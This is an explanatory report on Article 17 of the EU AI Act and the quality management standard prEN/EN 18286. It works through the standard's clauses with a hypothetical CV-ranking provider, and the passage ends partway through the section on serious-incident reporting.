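# The AI quality management standard prEN 18286 and Article 17 of the EU AI Act

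## What Article 17 requires and how the standard is laid out

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk and places its most detailed duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. One of those duties, in Article 17, is to run a quality management system (QMS), which is the set of written policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to make sure its products meet set requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, released a draft standard for building such a system, prEN 18286:2025, for public comment in October 2025 and published the final standard, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. The two texts number their clauses differently, so a clause number is ambiguous unless the version is named.

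Quality management is much older than AI. Companies of every kind use ISO 9001, the general international standard for it, and makers of medical devices have their own standard, ISO 13485. A quality management system (QMS) governs how an organisation works, and affects the product only indirectly. In a software company, it sets out who may approve a release, which tests must run first, where the results are recorded and what happens when a customer reports a fault. An auditor reads the procedures and then looks for evidence that the staff follow them.

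### Who has to comply, and from when

Article 17 binds providers of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws, listed in Annex I, already regulate. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) uses the Act's definition of a provider, which is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, for money or for free. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

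A hypothetical firm of 40 people sells software that ranks job applicants' CVs. The firm is the provider, and the employers who buy the software are deployers. Hiring is one of the Annex III uses, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement of the published standard, gives it as a key example of high-risk AI. An employer that put its own brand on the tool would replace the firm as the provider.

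Article 17 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to Annex I products. Lawmakers explained in a recital that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule.

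Those dates have exceptions. If the firm sells a first copy before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design after that date, it can keep selling the product without meeting Article 17. If it does make a significant change, all the duties apply at once. The recital on the subject doesn't make clear whether retraining the ranking model would count as a significant change, and this may be the most important question for a product of this kind. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change the design.

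The Digital Omnibus removed machinery, one of the Annex I product groups, from the direct scope of Article 17. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It may also exempt several other product groups from parts of Article 17 where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

The same law rewrote Article 17(2), on proportionality. A provider may fit its QMS to the size of its organisation, and the new wording names small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the slightly larger "small mid-caps". The provider must still keep the rigour and level of protection required for compliance. According to another recital, all SMEs, which would normally include a firm of 40 people, should also be able to set up a QMS in the simplified way that the Act had reserved for microenterprises.

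### The thirteen points

The Digital Omnibus left Article 17(1) alone. Its opening words oblige the provider to have a QMS that ensures compliance with the Act, and to document it in an orderly way as written policies, procedures and instructions. Thirteen elements follow as a minimum:

- (a) a strategy for complying with the Act, including the conformity assessment (the check, before release, that a system meets the requirements) and the handling of later modifications;
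- (b) methods for designing the system, and for controlling and verifying the design;
- (c) methods for development, quality control and quality assurance;
- (d) examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, with a set frequency;
- (e) the technical specifications the provider will apply, standards included, and its other means of meeting the requirements wherever harmonised standards fall short or the provider does not apply them in full;
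- (f) data management, from acquisition and labelling through to retention;
- (g) the risk management system that Article 9 requires;
- (h) post-market monitoring, the collection and review of experience with a system after its release;
- (i) procedures for reporting serious incidents;
- (j) communication with authorities, customers, other companies in the chain and notified bodies (the independent assessors that member states appoint);
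- (k) record-keeping;
- (l) management of resources, including security of supply;
- (m) an accountability framework, which sets out what management and staff answer for under each of the other points.

Some of these points have little content of their own. Points (g), (h) and (i) bring other articles of the Act into the QMS, and point (e) refers to the essential requirements for the high-risk system itself. These are set out in Articles 8 to 15 and cover such things as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 covers the organisation behind the system and gives little detail on method. For example, point (d) requires the CV firm to test its ranking software at set intervals but does not specify what a sufficient test is or how often to repeat it. BSI, the British standards body, says in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the Commission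 asked for a detailed QMS standard because the Act does not define one.

### How a standard gains legal effect

Under EU product law, lawmakers have long set the result that a product must achieve, while standards bodies write down a way of achieving it. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it sends a request to one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), reviews the resulting standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

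Once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities then treat the company as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard remains voluntary. The European Commission's request describes this presumption for Articles 9 to 15 but does not name Article 17, so it is unclear how far the presumption applies to Article 17. The presumption lasts only while the standard's reference remains listed in the Official Journal.

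EN 18286 took a year to go from an agreed draft to citation. A working group of Joint Technical Committee 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, agreed the draft on 14 October 2025. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a retailer's catalogue entry, lists 30 October as the date the draft was submitted to public enquiry. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments and vote, ran until 22 January 2026.

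CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that AI Act drafts could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. This draft nevertheless went to a second ballot, the formal vote. A later record, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date for that vote. It gives no vote counts for either ballot, so it is unclear how large the majority was, how many countries objected, and what they objected to.

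Sources give two approval dates. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June, while Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, gives 12 July. The procedure in CEN's *Formal Vote* explains both. Staff circulate the result one business day after the deadline, in this case on 12 June, and the text counts as ratified exactly one month later.

National bodies then issued the standard under their own labels, BSI on 23 July and the Estonian body EVS (2026) with effect from 3 August. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced this on 19 October. BSI had said in its July launch notice that the standard gave a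 presumption of conformity, almost twelve weeks before the citation that creates one.

### The draft, clause by clause

The first three clauses of the draft contain the scope, an empty list of normative references and the definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

Under clause 4, the provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its systems, decide which systems the QMS covers, write a compliance strategy and control its documents. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities to people with the authority to carry them out. Under clause 6, the provider must plan for the risk that the QMS itself will fail, which is separate from the risks of the AI system, and set measurable quality objectives. Clause 7 covers support, meaning money, time, competent staff, and communication inside and outside the company.

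Clause 8, "Product realization", covers a system from the choice of its intended purpose (the use the provider specifies for it, including the context and conditions) through requirements, design, testing and data to the technical documentation and instructions for use. Clause 9 applies from release and covers versions, suppliers, changes, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities (failures to fulfil a requirement). Under clause 10, the provider reviews at planned intervals whether the QMS as a whole works, and manages changes to it.

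The rest of the draft consists of annexes. Annex A gives advice on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system may affect, and Annex B relates the draft to other AI standards. Annexes C and D match the draft's clauses with those of ISO 9001 and of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Annex ZA links the draft's clauses to the Act.

The verb in each clause determines how strictly it binds a company. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, and a company that skips one cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Clause 8.4.1 of the draft uses "shall", so the CV firm must write test plans with numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting the results. Clause 8.6, on environmental impact, uses "should" throughout.

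The distinction matters especially for recruitment software. Clause 8.4.2.2 of the draft recommends that the provider consider consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. In an example under the clause about AI systems to manage or recruit workers, the drafters call consulting workers and their representatives "essential". But the example only illustrates the clause, which uses "should". An auditor who found that the provider had consulted nobody could criticise the omission but could not record a nonconformity against that clause.

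The draft standard does not always use "shall" and "should" consistently. For example, the provider "shall" continually improve the QMS under clause 4.1 but "should" do so under clause 10.3.

### Quality as compliance

Clause 3.1.19 of the draft defines quality more narrowly than ordinary quality management does, as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note beneath the definition confirms the difference from ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations.

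CEN-CENELEC reached this wording by editing the definition in ISO 9000, the vocabulary that accompanies ISO 9001. ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. The drafters removed "degree of" and "inherent" and put "regulatory" before "requirements". They also narrowed the definition of "requirement" to exclude needs that are "generally implied". This makes quality close to a yes-or-no matter of whether a system has the characteristics that the law demands, and exceeding those demands does not count as higher quality.

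The CV firm's product can have perfect quality in this sense even if employers find it slow and ugly, but not if it ranks women below equally qualified men, however popular it is. The draft similarly defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks the applicable legal requirements or causes harm, so an employer's dissatisfaction with a clumsy screen doesn't count.

Customers still have a minor place in the draft. Clause 9.2.5, on supplier control, mentions "user requirements", and clause 10.2 recommends feedback from interested parties as input to the periodic review. Neither clause changes the purpose of the system. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate already has much of the system it needs, but it built that system partly to satisfy buyers, and it would have to set new objectives and review criteria based on the law.

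### Which clauses cover which point

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists which clauses cover which provisions of the law. The presumption of conformity applies to the clauses named there, within the limits of the standard's scope. The table gives the draft's entries for the thirteen points and for the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date.

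| Provision of the AI Act | Clauses in the draft's Annex ZA | Subject of those clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 17(1)(a) | 4.4, 9.3.1, 9.3.2, 9.3.3 | Compliance strategy; planning, review and follow-up of changes |
| 17(1)(b) | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 | Inception; design and development |
| 17(1)(c) | 8.4 | Verification and validation |
| 17(1)(d) | 8.4 | Verification and validation |
| 17(1)(e) | 4.4 | Compliance strategy, including the choice of standards |
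| 17(1)(f) | 8.5 | Data management |
| 17(1)(g) | 8.1 | Risk management, provided the system used complies with Article 9 |
| 17(1)(h) | 9.4 | Post-market monitoring |
| 17(1)(i) | 9.5 | Reporting of serious incidents |
| 17(1)(j) | 7.3 | Communication |
| 17(1)(k) | 4.5, 8.7 | Documented information; product documentation |
| 17(1)(l) | 7.1, 9.2 | Resources; supply chain |
| 17(1)(m) | 5.3.1, 5.3.2, 5.3.3 | Roles, responsibilities and authorities |
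| 11(1), first sentence | 8.7.1 | Technical documentation |

Annex ZA of the draft has entries for three further provisions. It maps most of clause 4 and parts of clause 5 to the opening sentence of Article 17(1), and clause 9.4 to Article 72, on post-market monitoring. It marks Article 17(2), the proportionality rule, as "Not covered". The draft's introduction does allow for the size of the provider, but a 40-person firm gets no presumption of conformity on how far it may simplify its QMS.

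Annex ZA omits large parts of the draft, including all of clauses 6 and 10, as well as 7.2 on competence, 9.1 on deployment and 9.6 on nonconformities. But it does list clause 4.1, which requires the provider to build its QMS "in accordance with the requirements of this document". On a natural reading, the provider must therefore meet every other "shall" in the draft, including those in the omitted clauses.

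The entry for point (c) looks incomplete. It lists only the testing clause for development, quality control and quality assurance, although clause 8.2.2 in the body of the draft also assigns these activities to the design clause.

The published standard, which the national standards bodies sell, has its own Annex ZA. The changes from the draft described here rest solely on a clause-level account by Modulos, a vendor of AI compliance software. The clauses have new numbers, so a company that prepared its files from the draft has to redo its cross-references. Annex ZA now lists 25 clauses for point (c) instead of one, which would fix the draft's thin entry. The clause on continual improvement and the annex on other harmonised standards are gone.

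Some outside evidence supports the change on improvement. The draft's scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a QMS, but the published scope, as reproduced by EVS and iTeh Standards, omits improvement. The product page for BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) still includes improving the system, but its outline follows the draft's headings so closely that it is weak evidence of what the final text contains. Article 17(1) has no point on continual improvement, so drafters would have had a reason to cut it if they wanted the standard to match the law. The new scope also adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

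EN 18286 no longer includes the draft's Annex B on other standards, which is inconvenient for newcomers. The annex showed providers which document would help with each essential requirement: prEN 18228 for risk management, prEN 18284 for data quality and governance, the two parts of prEN 18229 for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. Providers still have to choose how to meet those requirements under point (e), and must now consult the Official Journal's list to do so. EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act on that list.

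## Duties before release: strategy, design, testing, data and technical documentation

### The compliance strategy

Before it designs anything, the CV firm has to write the compliance strategy that point (a) of Article 17(1) calls for. CEN-CENELEC's draft starts one step earlier. Under draft clause 4.2, the firm works out which legal requirements apply to its product and keeps that list under review. Draft clause 4.4.1 then names five elements that the strategy must contain:

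- compliance of the QMS itself, by following the draft;
- compliance with the essential requirements;
- post-market monitoring;
- the handling of serious incidents;
- data management.

The evidence is the strategy itself, kept as a controlled document. The five elements leave out conformity assessment, although Article 17 names it. Article 17 also names modifications, which are covered because Annex ZA of the draft also lists the clauses on changes for point (a). None of the clauses listed for that point requires the provider to choose an assessment procedure, so a provider that simply copied the five headings would omit a decision it needs to record.

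For recruitment software that decision is easy. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, through the internal control procedure in Annex VI, without a notified body. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a set of BSI webinar slides, told their audience that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need a third-party assessment. This claim, made on a slide that advertises a BSI testing service, is wrong for recruitment software.

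### Choosing technical specifications

Most of the strategy concerns the essential requirements, and under point (e) the provider must say how it will meet them. Draft clause 4.4.2 lists what the provider must cover: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Draft clause 4.4.3 offers four routes, which a provider can combine. The provider can follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, follow common specifications (technical rules that the Commission may adopt when suitable standards are lacking), use another standard, or rely on its own solution. The draft's example of the last route is a maker of AI fall detectors that uses a method developed in-house after an in-depth risk assessment.

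The documentation a provider needs depends on how it meets the essential requirements. If it uses a cited standard or a common specification, it only has to record which requirements it meets that way. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it must list in the technical documentation every requirement that harmonised standards or common specifications don't fully cover, justify the measures it took instead, and hold objective evidence that they work. The same applies if a cited standard has an acknowledged gap. The draft is stricter here than Article 17, where point (e) requires only "the means", though Article 11 already requires documentation that demonstrates compliance.

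In December 2026 the first route is closed to the CV firm for the requirements that concern its software. The standards it would need are still drafts:

| Draft standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
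| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft in circulation in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |

The dates come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*, and from the list of unfinished standards on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality. The dataset standard, prEN 18284, builds on the bias standard and cites it as a normative reference, so it is unlikely to be ready first.

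The planned dates may slip. Both the risk management draft and the logging draft reached public enquiry about fifteen months after their due date of 12 February 2025. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that Germans could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026. EN 18286 took about three months to go from approval to citation. If prEN 18228 appears on time and takes as long to be cited, the firm will have a cited risk management standard around the end of June 2027, five months before its duties begin.

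The plan for the prEN 18229 series has also changed since the QMS draft came out. In October 2025, Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. Logging, transparency and human oversight now each have their own part. Draft clause 8.4.1 refers readers to Part 2 for help with testing accuracy, but Part 2 now covers transparency. Naderi and colleagues were still presenting the two-part version in July 2026. Annex B of the QMS draft is also inconsistent about prEN 18284, describing it as the dataset standard in one place and as the "conformity assessment framework" in another.

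Unless the Commission adopts common specifications in the meantime, the firm has to justify its own measures for each essential requirement. For human oversight, for example, it would describe what a recruiter sees on the screen, explain why that is enough for the recruiter to notice and overrule a bad ranking, and keep the results of a trial in which recruiters did so. It can use methods from the draft standards, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity and its text may change, so the firm would still have to defend every choice on its merits.

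### Risks from the product and risks to the QMS

Point (g) brings the risk management system of Article 9 into the QMS, and the draft adds very little to it. Draft clause 8.1, a single short paragraph, obliges the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system for each AI system throughout its life, and states that prEN 18228 "can be used for this, in whole or in part". Since Annex ZA makes coverage of point (g) conditional on compliance with Article 9, the provider has to establish that compliance separately. In their list of what EN 18286 leaves out, Naderi and colleagues state that the standard is not a risk management system.

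SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), a notice from the Finnish standards body, outlines the method in prEN 18228: the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a page on the German project, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document doesn't specify acceptable levels. Providers will therefore still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, even once prEN 18228 is finished.

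Suppose the CV firm trained its model on past hiring decisions and the model learned to mark down people with career breaks. The hazard is that learned pattern, and the harm is interference with applicants' right not to suffer discrimination. The draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For fundamental rights, severity includes the number of people affected, how hard the harm is to remedy, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed, which makes this harm hard to remedy. The firm must decide how large a difference between equally qualified men and women it can accept, and defend the figure. Its evidence is the record of that reasoning, the controls it chose, and proof that they work.

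Draft clause 6.1 deals with the risk that the QMS will fail. For example, the only engineer in a 40-person firm who knows how to run the bias tests might resign. The firm has to identify such weaknesses, plan a remedy, such as training a second engineer, and decide how to check that it worked. It must consider at least its compliance strategy, the AI techniques it uses, its dependence on information from other companies, and the staff and expertise available. prEN 18228 does not cover these risks, because its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. A firm that kept a single register for risks to the QMS and risks to applicants could easily list many business risks and omit those to applicants.

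### From intended purpose to a tested product

Draft clause 8.2.2 repeats the wording of points (b), (c) and (d), on design, development and testing, almost exactly. The detail is in draft clauses 8.3 and 8.4, where each requirement builds on the one before, from the intended purpose to the final test. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, instead gives each of the three points its own chapter in its QMS guideline. This is easier to check against the law, but it makes that dependence harder to see.

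The table follows one requirement for the CV ranker through the draft. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Draft clause | Content for the CV ranker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | 8.3.1 | Rank applicants for office jobs, so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| AI system requirement | 8.3.2 | An applicant's sex must not affect the ranking | Approved requirement and record of its review |
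| Specification | 8.3.2 | Swapping a man's first name for a woman's changes the share of CVs in the top fifth by at most 1 percentage point | Specification in the technical documentation |
| Test plan | 8.4.1 | Rank 2,000 CVs twice, once with each name, under fixed conditions | Test plan with the 1-point limit |
| Verification | 8.4.1 | 20.6% with men's names and 19.9% with women's reach the top fifth, so the system passes | Results, conclusions and any action taken |
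| Validation | 8.4.2 | On past applications, 48% of qualified men and 39% of qualified women reach the top fifth; the limit is 5 points, so the system fails | Validation plan, results and action taken |

In the draft, an AI system requirement translates the law into an explicit feature that engineers can build. Each requirement must be complete, unambiguous, possible to verify or validate, and consistent with the others. For example, if a firm building a CV ranker defines accuracy as agreement with employers' past decisions, and those employers favoured men, its accuracy requirement conflicts with its equality requirement. The firm must review and approve its requirements before release, and should find the conflict then.

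Verification checks the product against its specification. The test plan has to suit the intended purpose and any misuse the firm can reasonably foresee, and it must set the test conditions so that others can reproduce the result. In the example, the gap of 0.7 percentage points is within the limit. The firm chose that limit itself; neither the Act nor the draft supplies it. A limit of 10 points would also be numerical, but a firm would struggle to reconcile one so loose with its risk criteria.

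Validation tests whether the specification was good enough for the job. The draft defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are "adequate for an intended purpose". The CV firm takes 6,000 past applications and asks experienced recruiters to judge, without seeing names, who was qualified. They find 1,500 men and 1,000 women qualified. The software puts 720 of those men (48%) in the top fifth but only 390 of the women (39%), a gap of nine percentage points. Swapping first names could not have exposed this problem, because it left career breaks and part-time work unchanged. The product met its specification, but the specification was inadequate, so the firm has to rewrite it, correct the model and test again before release.

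The draft sets no minimum sample size. With a tenth as many applications, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the firm could not tell whether it had a problem. An auditor who checks only that a limit and a result exist would not notice that the sample was too small.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation dataset" to mean the data on which they compare versions of a model during development. A note in the draft standard distinguishes this sense of "validation" from the standard's own, so a good score on such a dataset does not fulfil the duty in clause 8.4.2.

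Draft clause 8.4.2 meets most of point (d) because it covers validation during and after development and requires the provider to set the frequency. For the CV firm, that might mean validating every new model version and at least every six months. Point (d) also requires testing before development, but the draft covers this only in clause 8.2.2, which its Annex ZA does not list for point (d). A cautious firm would fill the gap by examining its candidate training data, and any model it buys, before development starts. It must also complete validation before releasing modifications, even those that do not count as a substantial modification.

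For companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, most of the new work will probably be in this part of prEN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for management, planning and support, and lowest for controls on individual products. This is their own assessment, and BSI sells certification to both standards, but it is consistent with the draft, under which each AI system needs its own requirements and tests.

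### Data management

Point (f) lists nine data operations, followed by a catch-all for anything else done to the data before release. Draft clause 8.5 copies the list item by item but requires the procedures "as appropriate and proportionate to the risk" of the system, a qualification that point (f) lacks. The Act's proportionality rule, Article 17(2), refers to the size of the organisation. A firm that skipped a procedure because it considered the risk low could cite the draft in support but might still fail to comply with the Act.

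The draft adds four processes to the Act's list:

- data requirements, meaning what data the system needs;
- data planning;
- data preparation;
- data decommissioning.

The last three also appear in *EN ISO/IEC 8183:2024*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for a standard on the life cycle of data in AI that the draft doesn't cite. The most concrete addition is decommissioning, which requires a provider retiring an AI system to have a mechanism for destroying or archiving the data it no longer uses. The CV firm holds thousands of people's employment histories. Data protection law may oblige it to delete them, but an authority may later ask how it trained the model. The draft permits reuse in certain situations and forbids destruction that would prevent the provider from complying with the law, but the firm has to work out which records to keep.

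As evidence, the firm needs written procedures for each operation and proof that it follows them. A labelling procedure, for example, would set out who decides whether a CV in the training set counts as "suitable", what instructions that person follows and how the firm resolves disagreements.

The firm can do all of this and still have poor data. If it labels a CV "suitable" whenever an employer hired the applicant, for example, it can train its model on employers' past prejudice. Article 10 of the Act covers data quality, including measures to find and correct bias in datasets. The draft leaves bias to prEN 18283 and datasets to prEN 18284. Until the Commission cites standards for Article 10, the firm has to devise its own bias checks and justify them under clause 4.4.3 of the draft.

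### Technical documentation and instructions for use

The strategy and procedures described so far belong to the QMS, and under the draft their documentation is common to all of a provider's AI systems. Technical documentation concerns one system, and Article 11 requires it to include at least the elements in Annex IV of the Act. That annex has nine headings:

1. a general description of the system;
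2. its elements and how the provider developed it, including data and testing;
3. its monitoring, functioning and control, including its limitations;
4. why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate;
5. the risk management system;
6. changes over the system's life;
7. the harmonised standards applied and, where the provider applied none, its own solutions;
8. the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally declares that the system meets the requirements;
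9. the post-market monitoring system.

Draft clause 8.7.1 is much shorter. It requires "comprehensive, detailed, technical and specific information" that demonstrates compliance to auditors, notified bodies and authorities. The provider must also amend outdated documents when the system changes and inform those concerned. The clause does not mention Annex IV, and Annex ZA of the draft lists only the first sentence of Article 11(1) as covered, which is the duty to have the documentation and keep it current.

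A provider could therefore satisfy the draft clause and still miss something the Act requires. For example, Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed by the responsible people. The draft requires the CV firm to keep its results and conclusions in writing and to identify its documents by details such as title, date or author, but it does not require a signature. The published standard addresses this by also requiring every item in Annex IV to be present. In practice, the firm should use the annex as its table of contents and put the specification, the failed validation and the later corrections under the second heading.

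The Act allows small companies, such as a firm of 40 people, to present the Annex IV elements in a simplified form. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a collection of the official texts, describes the July 2026 amendment as simplifying documentation duties for SMEs and small mid-caps. Entries can be brief, but on a natural reading every element must still be included, so this relief does not conflict with the condition in the published standard.

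Instructions for use are for the employers who buy the product. Draft clause 8.7.2 requires the instructions to be clear to their intended readers, some of whom will have no technical background, and to explain how to install the system and use it for its intended purpose. They must also state what maintenance the system needs and how often. Where applicable, they set out what the employer must do so that affected people, here job applicants, can contribute to post-market monitoring.

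The firm must also take account of the instructions when it validates the product. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every CV in the top half of the list, a trial in which recruiters opened only the first ten would show little about how the product performs when used as instructed. Article 13 of the Act separately lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's accuracy and known limitations. Annex ZA of the draft has no entry for Article 13, so the firm must check its instructions against the Act itself.

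## Duties after release and across the organisation: changes, monitoring, incidents, records and accountability

### Changes to the product

Suppose the CV firm corrects its model, passes validation and sells the first version to employers in February 2028. Article 17(1)(a) also requires it to have procedures for managing modifications. Most changes need only an internal review, but a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), so the firm must be able to tell which changes are substantial.

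A change is a substantial modification if the firm did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Rewording a button does neither, while extending the ranker from office jobs to warehouse jobs alters the intended purpose. Retraining the model on new CVs is harder to classify, because it can change how it ranks men and women even if nobody edits the code.

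Clause 9.3 of CEN-CENELEC's draft requires a process for controlling planned changes and reviewing the consequences of unintended ones. For example, a supplier's update to the language model that extracts skills from CVs might shift the rankings. The firm has to judge the effect against its risk management system. If needed, it must act on any harm to quality, any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment, and any gap in monitoring. The draft has no test for when a change "affects" compliance, so the firm must write its own and record its reasoning each time.

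A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Draft clause 9.3.4 suggests describing the expected changes in performance, how to tell versions apart, the data, tests and numerical limits for each update, and the likely impact.

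The CV firm might plan to retrain the model every three months and release a new version only if it stays within the limits of the first assessment (1 percentage point for swapped names, 5 points between qualified men and women) and agreement with experienced recruiters falls by no more than 2 points. The May version passes, and the firm releases it without a new assessment. The August version has a gap of 7 points, so employers keep the May version.

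Under this plan, agreement with recruiters could fall by 1.5 points in each of four updates, from 84% to 78%, and every update would still pass. The draft suggests assessing the cumulative impact of all pre-determined changes. The firm could do this by also setting a limit relative to the version it originally assessed, such as minimum agreement of 81%.

The wording of clause 9.3.4 could mislead a provider. Under the clause, a provider relying on pre-determined changes "can" document them, but the Act makes documentation a condition of the exemption. The draft's Annex ZA also omits the clause from its entry for point (a), so following the clause gives no presumption of conformity.

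Products first sold before December 2027 stay exempt only until they undergo a "significant change" in design, which recital 177 of the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The maker of a product that never had a conformity assessment cannot claim that retraining was planned in one, so a firm that wants to keep the exemption should be cautious about any retraining.

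### Monitoring the product in use

Point (h) requires post-market monitoring, which under draft clause 9.4 runs from release until nobody uses the system. In slides for a July webinar, BSI (2026) found no equivalent in ISO 9001 and only a review of the organisation's own performance in ISO/IEC 42001. A firm with either certificate would therefore have to build most of its post-market monitoring from scratch.

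The provider first sets the scope of its monitoring by deciding which systems to monitor, what their quality objectives are and what the monitoring is for. It then chooses qualitative or quantitative indicators of whether its risk controls work. The annexes to AESIA's guideline on monitoring list indicators for user actions and security. For the ranker, one useful indicator of user actions would be how often recruiters overrule the ranking. If they almost never do, they may be approving it without reading the CVs.

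Information can come from employers, end users, logs, authorities, complaints and serious incidents, and the draft also requires feedback from affected people. The firm would learn little about a hiring tool from complaints alone. The European Commission's introductory web page, *AI Act*, gives hiring as an example of a decision where it can be difficult to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The firm therefore has to look for patterns across applications that no single applicant could see.

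Draft clause 9.4.7 requires the provider to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The clause names four kinds of threshold, here with invented values for the ranker:

| Kind of threshold | Example for the CV ranker |
|---|---|
| Single event | One confirmed case in which the software marked an applicant down for age |
| Several events in a set period | Five credible complaints of discrimination in a month |
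| Drift over time | The gap between older and younger qualified applicants grows for three months running |
| Tolerance | A gap of up to 5 percentage points is acceptable; anything above it is a breach |

As in validation, the tolerance works only with enough data. If an employer has 12 qualified applicants over 50 in a month, moving one of them into the top fifth changes that group's rate by more than 8 percentage points. The firm would have to combine data from several months or employers, while checking that a problem at one employer doesn't disappear in the average.

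Some monitoring needs sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin if the firm wants to compare ethnic groups. The Digital Omnibus moved the rules on using such data to detect bias into a new Article 4a. The provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

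Often only the employer can see the system working. The firm may see the rankings but not who gets an interview, and it may see nothing if the software runs on the employer's servers. In that case, draft clause 9.4.6 requires the provider to include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where they are needed to reduce risk, and to consider specifying tools and the skills the employer's staff need. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system based on those instructions. The draft doesn't set a schedule for sending results back, so the firm should agree one in the contract. For example, the employer could send counts of applicants and interviews by age group every quarter.

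Article 72 requires the provider to base its monitoring on a plan and include the plan in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment software. The draft standard requires planned and documented monitoring but does not list what the plan must contain.

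### Reporting serious incidents

Point (i) requires the provider to have procedures for reporting serious incidents in accordance with Article 73. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their age is a breach of fundamental rights law.

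In the draft, CEN-CENELEC replaced that part of the definition's reference to obligations under "Union law" with "applicable regulatory requirements", a term that includes "at least" the AI Act. A firm that counted only breaches of the AI Act would miss breaches of the EU's ban on age discrimination in employment, which is in a separate directive.

The draft copies the three time limits from Article 73 but leaves out when they start:

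| Subject | Article 73 | Draft clause 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | At most 2 days after becoming aware | At most 2 days, no start given |
| Widespread infringement | At most 2 days after becoming aware | Not mentioned |
| Death | At most 10 days after becoming aware | At most 10 days, no start given |
| Other serious incidents | At most 15 days after becoming aware | At most 15 days, no start given |
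| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed |
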